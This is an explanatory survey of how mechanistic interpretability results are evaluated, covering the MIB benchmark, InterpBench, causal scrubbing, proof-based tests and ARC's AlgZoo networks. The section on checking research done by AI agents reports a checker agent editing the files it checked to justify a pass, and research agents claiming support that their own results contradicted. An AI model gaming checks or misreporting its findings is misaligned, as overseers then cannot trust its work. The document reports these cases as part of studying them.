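MIB tests a proposed circuit by ablating the rest of the model, replacing activations outside the circuit with those from a counterfactual prompt. This prompt closely resembles the original but has a different correct answer, for example because one of the names has changed. If the circuit is responsible for the model's original answer, the model should still prefer that answer.

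Let *m* be the strength of that preference, meaning the model's raw score for the original answer minus its raw score for the counterfactual one. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

faithfulness(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *N* is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the preference is 3 in the full model and −2 with everything ablated. A circuit with a preference of 2 has recovered 4 of the 5 points between them, so its faithfulness is 0.8. A circuit can also score above 1. If it leaves out parts that normally push against the correct answer, its preference might rise to 4 and its faithfulness to 1.2.

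A circuit containing almost the whole model will nearly always be faithful, so MIB tests circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model's connections. It summarises the results with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, and zero is best.

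The two can disagree. In this invented example, the four middle columns give the average faithfulness over each quarter of the size range.

| | Smallest circuits | Second quarter | Third quarter | Largest circuits | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Method B | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Method B has the better CPR, although its circuits behave less like the model at every circuit size. CPR is useful for finding the parts that help the model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what it does badly.

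### Which methods find the best circuits

The most direct way to find a circuit is to intervene on one component at a time and measure the effect, which requires a separate run of the model for each component. Attribution methods need less compute because they estimate all the effects at once using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each part. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does this for the connections between components. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the original and the counterfactual input. Mask optimization instead trains a number for each part that determines whether to keep it.

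Mueller and colleagues found that attribution and mask optimization did best. The private test results in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) show how large the differences are. Ranking connections at random gives a CMD of about 0.7, while both versions of EAP-IG reach 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 and 0.00, to two decimal places, on arithmetic in Llama. EAP-IG's refinement of EAP doesn't always help on harder tasks as it does on simple ones, since plain EAP is the best baseline on the challenging ARC questions at 0.18, and the two versions of EAP-IG score 0.22 and 0.37.

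### Interchange interventions

The variable track tests more specific hypotheses. Someone might suspect that a model adds two-digit numbers as children learn to, by carrying a 1 when the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and that certain features hold the carry. An interchange intervention tests this by copying a value from one run of the model into another:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small program with the carry as one of its steps.
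2. Choose a base prompt, such as 17 + 25, where the program carries 1, and a second prompt, such as 13 + 24, where it carries 0.
3. Run the model on the second prompt and save the values of the features that supposedly hold the carry.
4. Run the model on the base prompt, overwrite those features with the saved values, and let the rest of the computation continue.
5. Make the same swap in the program and compare the answers.

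Without its carry, 17 + 25 comes to 32, so the hypothesis predicts that the model will answer "32". If it still answers "42", the swap has not removed the carry. If it answers "37", the swap has brought over the whole second sum. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

The competing methods divide the activations into features in different ways. The simplest swaps all the activations at one place in the model. Others use a trained mask to select individual neurons, principal components or SAE features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in the activations by training on interchange interventions whose correct outcomes are known. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers. The last two rows are later submissions, and a dash means that nobody submitted a result.

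| Method | Country of a city | Carry in addition | Position of the correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 58 | 54 | 77 |
| Selected neurons | 53 | 47 | 66 |
| Selected SAE features | 50 | 38 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 48 | 37 | 53 |
| All activations | 47 | 35 | 46 |
| Orthogonal projection (2025) | 70 | 53 | – |
| Non-linear featurizer (2025) | 70 | – | 81 |

DAS did best among the original methods, but it trains on what the test measures. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, because the same masking procedure selects both. SAE features did no better than neurons, so training a dictionary brought no benefit on these tasks. This fits SAEs' disappointing results in AxBench and in Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests.

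A low score may reflect a wrong hypothesis rather than a bad method. On the carry in Gemma 2, the original methods all averaged between 29 and 33 per cent, and DAS was not even the best of them. The methods may have failed to find the carry, or Gemma may not compute one. Nikankin and colleagues have argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". If Gemma does, the hypothesis that it computes a carry would be wrong, and no method could score well on it.

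### Do the results show progress?

Mueller and colleagues conclude that their results increase confidence that the field has made real progress. Two comparisons give this some support. One version of EAP-IG, a newer method than EAP, cuts the CMD on IOI in Qwen 2.5 from EAP's 0.15 to 0.02 on hidden test data. DAS beats principal component analysis, a much older technique, on most of the variables. Researchers who report only their own favourable examples couldn't have established either result.

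But the progress is in locating mechanisms, and a method can do well on the circuit track without describing what any component does. The tasks are also familiar. Researchers had studied IOI heavily for years before MIB adopted it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, explains that circuit discovery has stayed largely confined to the same few tasks because attribution methods need matched pairs of prompts, which are difficult to construct.

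The inference also assumes that a more faithful circuit is a better account of the model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using circuits that four automated methods had found for four tasks. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, measuring each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts and how often it gave the same answer as the full model on another set. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the more faithful circuit matched the model's answer less often than the other circuit did.

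Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to ablation, which changes the inputs that the remaining parts receive. A circuit may score well because it tolerates those unusual inputs, even if it captures less of what the model normally does. When the team restored selected original signals in 100 of the misranked pairs, 96 were then ranked correctly. The kind of ablation also matters. On a task about completing years, the team compared variants of a published circuit with some connections swapped for others. Faithfulness misranked 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, but 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. MIB's choice of counterfactual prompts therefore looks sensible.

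The test is imperfect because its measure of agreement also relies on ablation. That measure considers only the top answer, whereas the main faithfulness score considers the whole probability distribution, so some disagreement between them is to be expected. The finding is a good reason not to read much into a difference between a CMD of 0.03 and one of 0.02, but it is no reason to doubt that 0.03 is better than 0.7.

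Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a larger problem, which is that circuits often fail to reproduce the model's mistakes. Circuits from one manual and three automated methods agreed with GPT-2 on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the IOI prompts that it answers correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it gets wrong. When GPT-2 named the wrong person, the circuits usually named the right one. The manual circuit still had a faithfulness of 0.956, because faithfulness is an average over prompts that the model mostly gets right.

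Some of the gap on other tasks arises because the model's errors tend to be close calls, which any disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, several of the gaps on ARC shrank and one reversed, but the gap on IOI remained. The team recovered much of the missing computation by adding 63 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) at particular word positions to the manual circuit. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the model's errors, up from 14.2 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit therefore explained GPT-2's correct answers on the task well but its errors poorly, which limits its use for investigating the model's failures.

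### Networks with built-in answers

These scores would be easier to judge if researchers knew the true circuit. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the circuit is known in advance. Compiled networks are unusual, however, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic versions by training new networks to follow the compiled programs. They used interchange interventions, swapping a value in the program, making the matching swap in the network, and penalising the network if the two outputs differed. An earlier form of this training let parts of the network with no counterpart in the program influence the output. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by swapping those parts too and penalising any change in the output.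 The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

Gupta and colleagues tested methods on 16 of these networks and found clear differences between methods that had performed similarly in earlier tests. ACDC, an automated search for circuits, outperformed a method that learns which components to keep (*p* ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, but plain EAP performed poorly.

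MIB includes four language models and an InterpBench network whose true connections are known, but success on that network may not transfer to the language models. The score on the InterpBench network is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. A version of EAP that uses average activations scored 0.78, ahead of one version of EAP-IG at 0.71. On IOI in GPT-2 the order reverses, with a CMD (lower is better) of 0.29 for the EAP version and 0.03 for EAP-IG. One network is little evidence, but anyone choosing between these two methods by their InterpBench scores alone would have picked the one that does much worse on GPT-2.

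There are good reasons to expect such reversals. Each InterpBench network performs a single task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Its training also discourages backup mechanisms, because swapping activations inside the circuit must change the output exactly as the matching swap does in the program. GPT-2 does have backups. In its IOI circuit, attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output, and when a researcher disables them, other heads take over. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell when they patched each group. It fell by 0.74 for the backups and only 0.14 for the name movers, which made the backups appear far more important. When the team also stopped later components from compensating, it fell by 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.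 A method could do well on InterpBench without having to account for such compensation.

Larger networks with known answers may be a long way off. *Tracr* concedes that researchers will probably never compile a full language model, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Even small networks with known answers take some effort to produce. When that project applied the InterpBench training to 30 more programs, only 8 of the resulting networks passed its checks.

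### New entries and a runaway score

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop, an annual meeting on interpreting language models, ran a shared task built on MIB, and four teams submitted ten methods. On IOI in GPT-2, the best CMD improved from 0.03 to 0.02, and a method that averages the scores of several others raised the best CPR from 2.30 to 2.43. The full results are more mixed than the summary by Arad and colleagues, which describes all the circuit submissions as matching or beating the strongest baselines. Many entries are missing for the larger models and harder tasks, and one team's method did very well on IOI but had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where a baseline had 0.09. Arad and colleagues find no clear winner, since the best method depends on the metric.

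Only one team entered the variable track. It submitted two methods that extend DAS with non-linear functions. Both clearly outperformed DAS on RAVEL, but the one tested on the carry variable did no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible featurizers can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have. The simpler method did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but both need the same kind of controls as probes.

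The largest improvement came from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which trains a score for every component. Each training step draws a random size *k*, keeps roughly the *k* highest-scoring components and adjusts the scores so that those components preserve the model's answer. This produces a nested series of circuits. The method took first place on MIB's public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

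A set of circuits that matched the full model exactly at every size would have a CPR of about 1. Arora and colleagues themselves point out that the preference for the correct answer has no upper limit, so large overshoots at some sizes can make up for poor faithfulness at others. They also criticise how CPR weights circuit size, because half of the range it covers consists of circuits containing more than 50 per cent of the model, where even a random ranking gains about 0.25. They propose a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit prefers the correct answer and gives more weight to small circuits. By that measure, their method is ahead of or close behind integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, depending on the kind of component.

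Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who have a competing method, found that most of Matryoshka attribution's CPR lead on MIB comes from overshoot. Their own method does better on CMD on the public test data. But they also found that Matryoshka attribution recovers the model's behaviour somewhat faster in small circuits than their method with its default settings. Matryoshka attribution is therefore probably a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the threefold improvement suggested by the leaderboard.

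They propose two further tests. The first removes the circuit and measures how much performance on the task drops. The second subtracts from that drop the average drop that the same removal causes on other tasks, because a circuit made of general-purpose parts may be necessary for IOI without being specific to it. MIB's scores don't include either test.

Arora and colleagues also extended MIB with more tasks and smaller units, including single neurons and SAE features. For 2026, BlackboxNLP announced a Reproducibility Challenge, inviting participants to retest published interpretability results against stronger baselines, including random ones, and on other models and data. It explicitly welcomed negative results. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed shared benchmarks covering recall, reasoning and safety-relevant capabilities among the field's open problems.

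### Checking research done by AI agents

MIB can rank methods automatically, but most interpretability research ends in an explanation that someone has to check. AI agents now produce such research by planning experiments, running them and writing reports. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system for checking this work that runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It reads the report and runs the code to check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings hold for new models or data.

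MechEvalAgent was tested on 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research. Agents produced 20 of them, half replicating published work and half exploring open questions. The other 10 were code repositories by human researchers. Human experts took 2.2 hours per piece on average to go through the same checklists. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for the agents' work and about an hour for the human repositories.

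The system agreed with the experts on more than 80 per cent of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found and 51 they had missed. Agreement dropped to about 45 per cent when the system couldn't run the code. More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, though these failures include faults such as missing packages as well as wrong results.

Some of the faults were serious. One agent reported that its experiment "strongly supports" a proposed IOI circuit, although in its own results the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training data. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but in its own results ablating that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

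In the evaluation of MechEvalAgent, only one expert reviewed each project, and the experts had helped write the paper. The system ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, so it had more chances than the experts to find problems. In early runs it sometimes justified a pass by editing the files it was checking, so the team restricted its access. It also missed 20 problems that the experts caught, including a result from one task that an agent had presented as an average over several. Bai and colleagues say that passing the checks doesn't guarantee good research, and suggest leaving judgements of novelty and importance to people.

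Checking 1,000 projects at 2.2 hours each would take one person more than a year of full-time work, and agents can produce projects much faster than that. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) calls manual evaluation impractical for automated research and instead tests whether an agent can reproduce the explanations in six published circuit studies. This takes less work, but an agent may have read the studies during training, and the published explanations may be incomplete, as the IOI circuit was. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds its test on InterpBench, a set of small networks whose correct circuits are known by construction. This removes doubt about the correct answers, but an agent that explains these networks well may still do badly on a real language model.

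## Small networks as a test of complete understanding

MIB scores circuits that each explain one behaviour of a language model, usually only in part. A complete explanation should be easier to find for a network small enough to study weight by weight. Researchers can use such networks to work out what a complete explanation would be and whether anyone has produced one.

### A network that adds on a circle

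The best-known candidate comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, so sums wrap around after 112. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network has 512 neurons and a little over 200,000 weights, and they trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

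Nobody told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to treat addition as rotation:

1. The network converts each input number, *a* and *b*, into the sine and cosine of an angle, *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. This places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The frequency *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round it.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
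3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights calculate cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

The network does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. One frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct one scores 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one scores about 1.4.

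The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The weights that turn neuron activations into answers consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and the remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the weights' size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the formula, the loss rose by only 3 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network do worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

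Deleting everything in the output except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. This is reassuring, but it also suggests that the explanation is incomplete. The idealised algorithm is better at addition than the network, so the network must contain something else that slightly hurts its performance. The effect is tiny, since both losses are below a millionth. Circuits for indirect object identification are incomplete in a similar way, because they reproduce GPT-2's correct answers much better than its mistakes.

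The explanation also clarified what happens during grokking, in which networks like this one first memorise the training pairs and then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, suddenly start answering new pairs correctly. Nanda and colleagues tracked the network's performance with only the five frequencies and without them. The rotation algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised.

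This is a success for the explanation because it revealed gradual progress where test scores showed only a jump. But the measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come. Nanda and colleagues also note that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

Researchers disagree about how complete the result is, and settling the disagreement would require a definition of full understanding. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the work to other algebraic operations, describes the algorithm as completely understandable. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) accepts the evidence that the network uses these frequencies, but says it is still challenging to fully understand how transformers do modular addition, particularly in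 theory.

### Testing explanations by swapping activations

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed one test, called causal scrubbing. An explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing swaps those activations and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

In the modular-addition network, for instance, the explanation implies that only the sum matters after the neurons compute their outputs. The pairs 10 + 20 and 100 + 43 both give 30, so their values along the ten directions should be interchangeable. A tester would run the network on 10 + 20, replace those values with the ones from 100 + 43, and replace everything that is irrelevant under the explanation with values from random pairs. If the explanation is right, the network should still output 30. The full procedure makes such swaps at every step the explanation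 describes.

This is stricter than testing which parts of a network matter, because it also tests what information those parts carry. It complements MIB's interchange interventions, which swap in values that should change the answer in a predicted way.

A good score still doesn't prove that an explanation is complete. Claiming that every activation matters, without explaining why, permits no swaps, so the network keeps its full performance. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside some measure of how specific the explanation is. Removing part of a network can also improve its performance, as it does in the modular-addition network, and that improvement could hide the damage done by a wrong claim elsewhere in the explanation.

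### Turning explanations into proofs

In 2024, Gross and colleagues proposed a test that deals with both problems by requiring a mathematical proof. The explanation has to help prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and the proof should be short.

The length requirement matters because anyone can prove a network's exact accuracy, without understanding it, by running it on every possible input. For a network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, that means about 16.8 million inputs. Anyone can also prove, with no work, that the accuracy is at least zero. A good explanation allows a proof that is much shorter than checking every input but still gives a bound close to the true accuracy. For example, if someone can show that the network always attends most to the largest number and then copies it, they don't need to check every combination of the other three.

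Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies for small transformers that do this task, and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. This is good evidence that proof length and tightness of the bound together measure something close to understanding.

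The main obstacle was a problem called compounding structureless errors. Trained weights look like a simple pattern plus leftover noise. The noise mostly averages out when the network runs, but a short proof can't check each piece of it, so the proof must use a worst-case estimate. In a deeper network, these estimates compound from layer to layer until the bound is almost uninformative. A researcher could therefore describe a network's mechanism correctly and still be unable to prove a useful bound.

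### Predicting behaviour more cheaply than sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, asks for a good estimate instead of a guaranteed bound. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) compares the estimate with the simplest alternative, running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

If the network's output has variance *V*, then the average of *N* random runs has an expected squared error of

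*V* / *N*.

An explanation passes if an algorithm can use it, without sampling, to estimate the average output at least this accurately in about the time that *N* runs would take. ARC conjectures that every network has such an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

The estimate has to be "mechanistic", meaning that the algorithm deduces it from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of the term but gives an example. Suppose the available explanation suggests that a network outputs 0 on average, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs that the algorithm checks. A sampling algorithm would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic algorithm would adjust its estimate only for those hundred inputs, because it has no structural evidence that they represent the rest.

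This looks perverse when the sampler is right, but ARC cares most about cases where sampling fails. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing it once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

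The first version of the principle allowed an "explanation" that only stated the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring accurate estimates across many randomly chosen situations, too many for the explanation to list the answer for each.

Unlike most interpretability researchers, ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanation by reading it. The explanation might be as long and as hard to follow as the network, so that only an algorithm could use it. Paul Christiano, who announced in 2026 that he was returning to lead ARC, discussed the example of a chess program in the comments on *Returning to ARC*. An algorithm should be able to use a good explanation to predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games would take. If the program were deliberately losing, the predicted chance of winning would fall. But the explanation wouldn't include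 a statement that the program wasn't trying, and nobody could learn the rules of chess from it.

ARC's test is precise, but it measures something different from what many people mean by understanding. A network could pass the test without anyone learning how it works. A researcher could have a correct and illuminating account of a network that is too vague to produce an accurate number.

### AlgZoo and its 432-parameter puzzle

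In January 2026, Jacob Hilton of ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks for trying this out. The networks are trained on simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The task ARC has studied longest is finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 3, 9, 5, the answer is the third position.

The networks for this task read one number at a time. After each number *x*, they update a short list of hidden values, *h*:

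new *h* = ReLU(*Ah* + *Bx*).

After the last number, a third set of weights turns *h* into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

ARC uses two measures to judge an explanation. The more practical one compares the explanation's error with the error from sampling, using the same amount of computation for both. The stricter one, surprise accounting, counts in bits the coincidences that the explanation relies on. A fact that had an even chance of being true counts as one bit, and two numbers that agree to within one part in 2,048 count as 11. The total also includes any surprise that remains once the explanation is known. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. If an explanation relies on more coincidences than training selected for, it has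 probably missed a reason that connects some of them.

The smallest network that ARC describes has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. In a version with weights that ARC chose by hand, one hidden neuron computes the second number minus the first, the other computes the first minus the second, and ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the output weights turn these values into a higher score for the first position.

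The trained version comes close to this. Its output is piecewise linear, so ARC could check each piece and show that the network is wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. This gives a predicted error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be that accurate. The explanation uses about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that are almost exactly equal. Training plausibly had to select for about that many bits, so ARC counts this network as fully understood.

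| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's explanation | Accuracy of hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling; probably close to full | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no adequate estimate | 99% |

Checking every piece becomes impractical as sequences get longer, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with sequence length. ARC reduced the work for the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries in the weights, but looked for features instead in the 432-parameter network.

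One of the 16 hidden neurons approximately tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent one. Others track the largest number with a different position left out. These features are useful because leaving out a position changes the maximum only if that position holds the largest number. ARC used the same idea to hand-build a network that is 99 per cent accurate.

This would be a respectable result by the standards of much interpretability work, because the features have clear meanings, follow from the weights, and can be used to build a working network. ARC considers the explanation incomplete for three reasons. The analysis covers 5 of the 16 neurons, and most of the others are more densely connected. ARC hasn't matched most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built network. It also hasn't worked out how the errors in its approximations add up, so it can't turn the explanation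 into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

Estimating the network's accuracy of 95.3 per cent by sampling 10,000 random sequences gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate would have to be at least that close for the same amount of computation. It would also have to stay that close on average when researchers add noise to the weights, so that a lucky guess would not be enough. ARC says it would regard matching sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough.

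### Attempts to solve it

Readers began working on the puzzle soon after ARC published it. The comment *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)* describes the behaviour of four neurons in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. This description fits their activations with an *R*² of 0.992. But the commenter could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour, and hadn't looked at most of the other neurons.

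Martin Keane went further and found that the network tracks position with a pattern that spirals through the hidden values over time, plus a smaller correction for whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Almost every ablation badly hurt accuracy, so the network has few spare neurons. Someone replied to ask whether he could turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then simplified the network by working out which neurons are active at each step, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. He wasn't sure this was quite what ARC had asked for, and his analysis doesn't produce the required estimate.

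A commenter on *Returning to ARC* makes the stronger claim that a tool called ATLAS can calculate the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly, and includes a summary written by the AI model Fable. According to the summary, the network fails only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close to separate. This is a plausible description of the network's errors, and much like what ARC proved for the 10-parameter network.

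There is reason to doubt the summary, however, because it reports an accuracy of 0.953019 both from the weights and from sampling, with a difference of exactly zero. Independent calculations should differ slightly, since even a million samples leave a typical error of about 0.0002. The exact match suggests that both figures came from the same set of inputs. If so, ATLAS sorted observed errors into categories, which is useful but doesn't predict how often they occur. This is hard to check because the commenter kept the code private.

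In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone for ARC and that he didn't think any existing approach to mechanistic interpretability could handle them. In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* on 31 August, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully and presented matching sampling as a practical intermediate target.

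### Better results on networks that have learned nothing

ARC has been more successful with untrained networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026), ARC estimated the average output of randomly weighted networks without running them. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of neurons.

The method, cumulant propagation, starts with statistics of the random inputs, such as their means and how they vary together. It calculates how each layer changes these statistics, keeping only the most important ones, until it reaches the output. In theory, for a fixed number of layers, it reaches the same accuracy as sampling faster by a factor proportional to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much. It could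 also estimate, to within 30 per cent, some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could usefully detect. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise it.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the source of this result, conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the process that produced the weights. For a trained network, the method would need the training history, because training can make unusual statistics important and cumulant propagation would discard them. ARC suspects that an algorithm could follow the training and record which statistics to track, but expects this to be much harder than the untrained case.

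Depth causes difficulty even in untrained networks. ARC launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms, with prizes of at least $100,000 in the later rounds. The first phase used random networks with 32 layers. According to jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd of 311 on the public leaderboard, methods using carefully chosen samples beat those using only formulas. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have come only about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own tests, the two approaches performed almost equally at the contest's width and depth, with formulas doing better on wider networks and sampling on deeper ones.

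He also reports that AI agents ran most of the experiments described in the final write-ups, under human direction. Manual effort, which Nanda and colleagues saw as one of the main limits in 2023, is less of a limit now, but sampling still has an advantage on deep networks.

### What complete understanding of a large model would involve

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, has described a three-part standard for "very ambitious" success on a large model.

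Researchers would first need a way to divide the model, or one of its behaviours, into parts. They should then be able to pick almost any part at random and understand it very well. Choosing at random stops them from reporting only the easy parts. Finally, they would have to combine what they know about the parts into an overall understanding that lets them answer interesting questions, such as whether the model is deceiving its developers.

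Greenblatt defines understanding a part very well as accounting for 90 per cent of the optimisation that went into it. For a whole model, this would roughly mean that someone could use the explanation to build an AI that works as well as the original would have with 90 per cent of its training compute. He expects this to correspond to explaining well over 99 per cent of the loss, because the last small improvements in loss take most of the compute.

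This is far beyond what researchers have achieved on large models. The SAE that cut GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute wasn't even an explanation, since most of its features had yet to be explained. Greenblatt estimates that the explanation of curve detectors, a well-studied group of neurons in an image classifier, accounts for about 50 per cent of the loss but probably well under 10 per cent of the optimisation.

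He also estimates how long a full explanation would be. Human concepts allow some compression, but he thinks that the explanation would be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, this gives at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. The arithmetic works if each parameter holds one bit of information and each word holds ten:

10¹² bits ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 bits per word = 10⁸ words.

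Reading the explanation at 250 words a minute would take more than three years of full-time work. The factor of 1,000 is a guess, and the total changes in proportion to it, but an explanation 100 times shorter would still fill 2,000 pages. No one could hold all of this in mind, so people would probably need software to search it and answer questions about it. In practice, Greenblatt's standard is therefore closer to ARC's than it first appears, although he still expects each part to make sense to a person.

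### Does failure on tiny networks predict failure on large ones?

Hilton argues that large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, so fully understanding a large model would require understanding how it does them. He therefore considers full understanding of the AlgZoo networks practically a prerequisite for the ambitious version of interpretability, and thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models.

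The argument is a little weaker than it sounds, because a large model may do the same task in a way that is easier to understand. The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, while ARC's hand-built version needed 22. Training had to find a solution with fewer neurons than the hand-built one, which may be why the neurons are so entangled and why almost every ablation hurts performance. A large model has far more neurons, but it must also use them to store far more information.

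Cammarata offers some support for this reply in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that InceptionV1, the image classifier used in much of the early work, looked tangled mainly because of flaws in its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. A network that is hard to read may therefore be a poor guide to other networks. But the improvement came from the architecture, not size, and having neurons that are easy to interpret is still far from having an estimate that matches sampling.

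Network size is a poor measure of how hard a network is to understand. The modular-addition network has about 500 times as many parameters as the one ARC tried and failed to fully understand, yet researchers know much more about how it works because its task has an elegant mathematical solution that the network happened to learn. Success in explaining a small network is therefore weak evidence that large ones can be explained, since most of what language models do probably has no such neat description.

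Christiano replies that ARC hopes to find explanations of large models automatically, by a search similar to training, rather than by hand. In that case, the slow progress on AlgZoo reflects the limits of human patience more than the limits of what is possible. He is very confident that good explanations exist. He puts the chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network at below 50 per cent, and ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. But an automatic method should still work on small networks first, and so far ARC's methods match sampling only on untrained networks and a few very small or specially structured problems.

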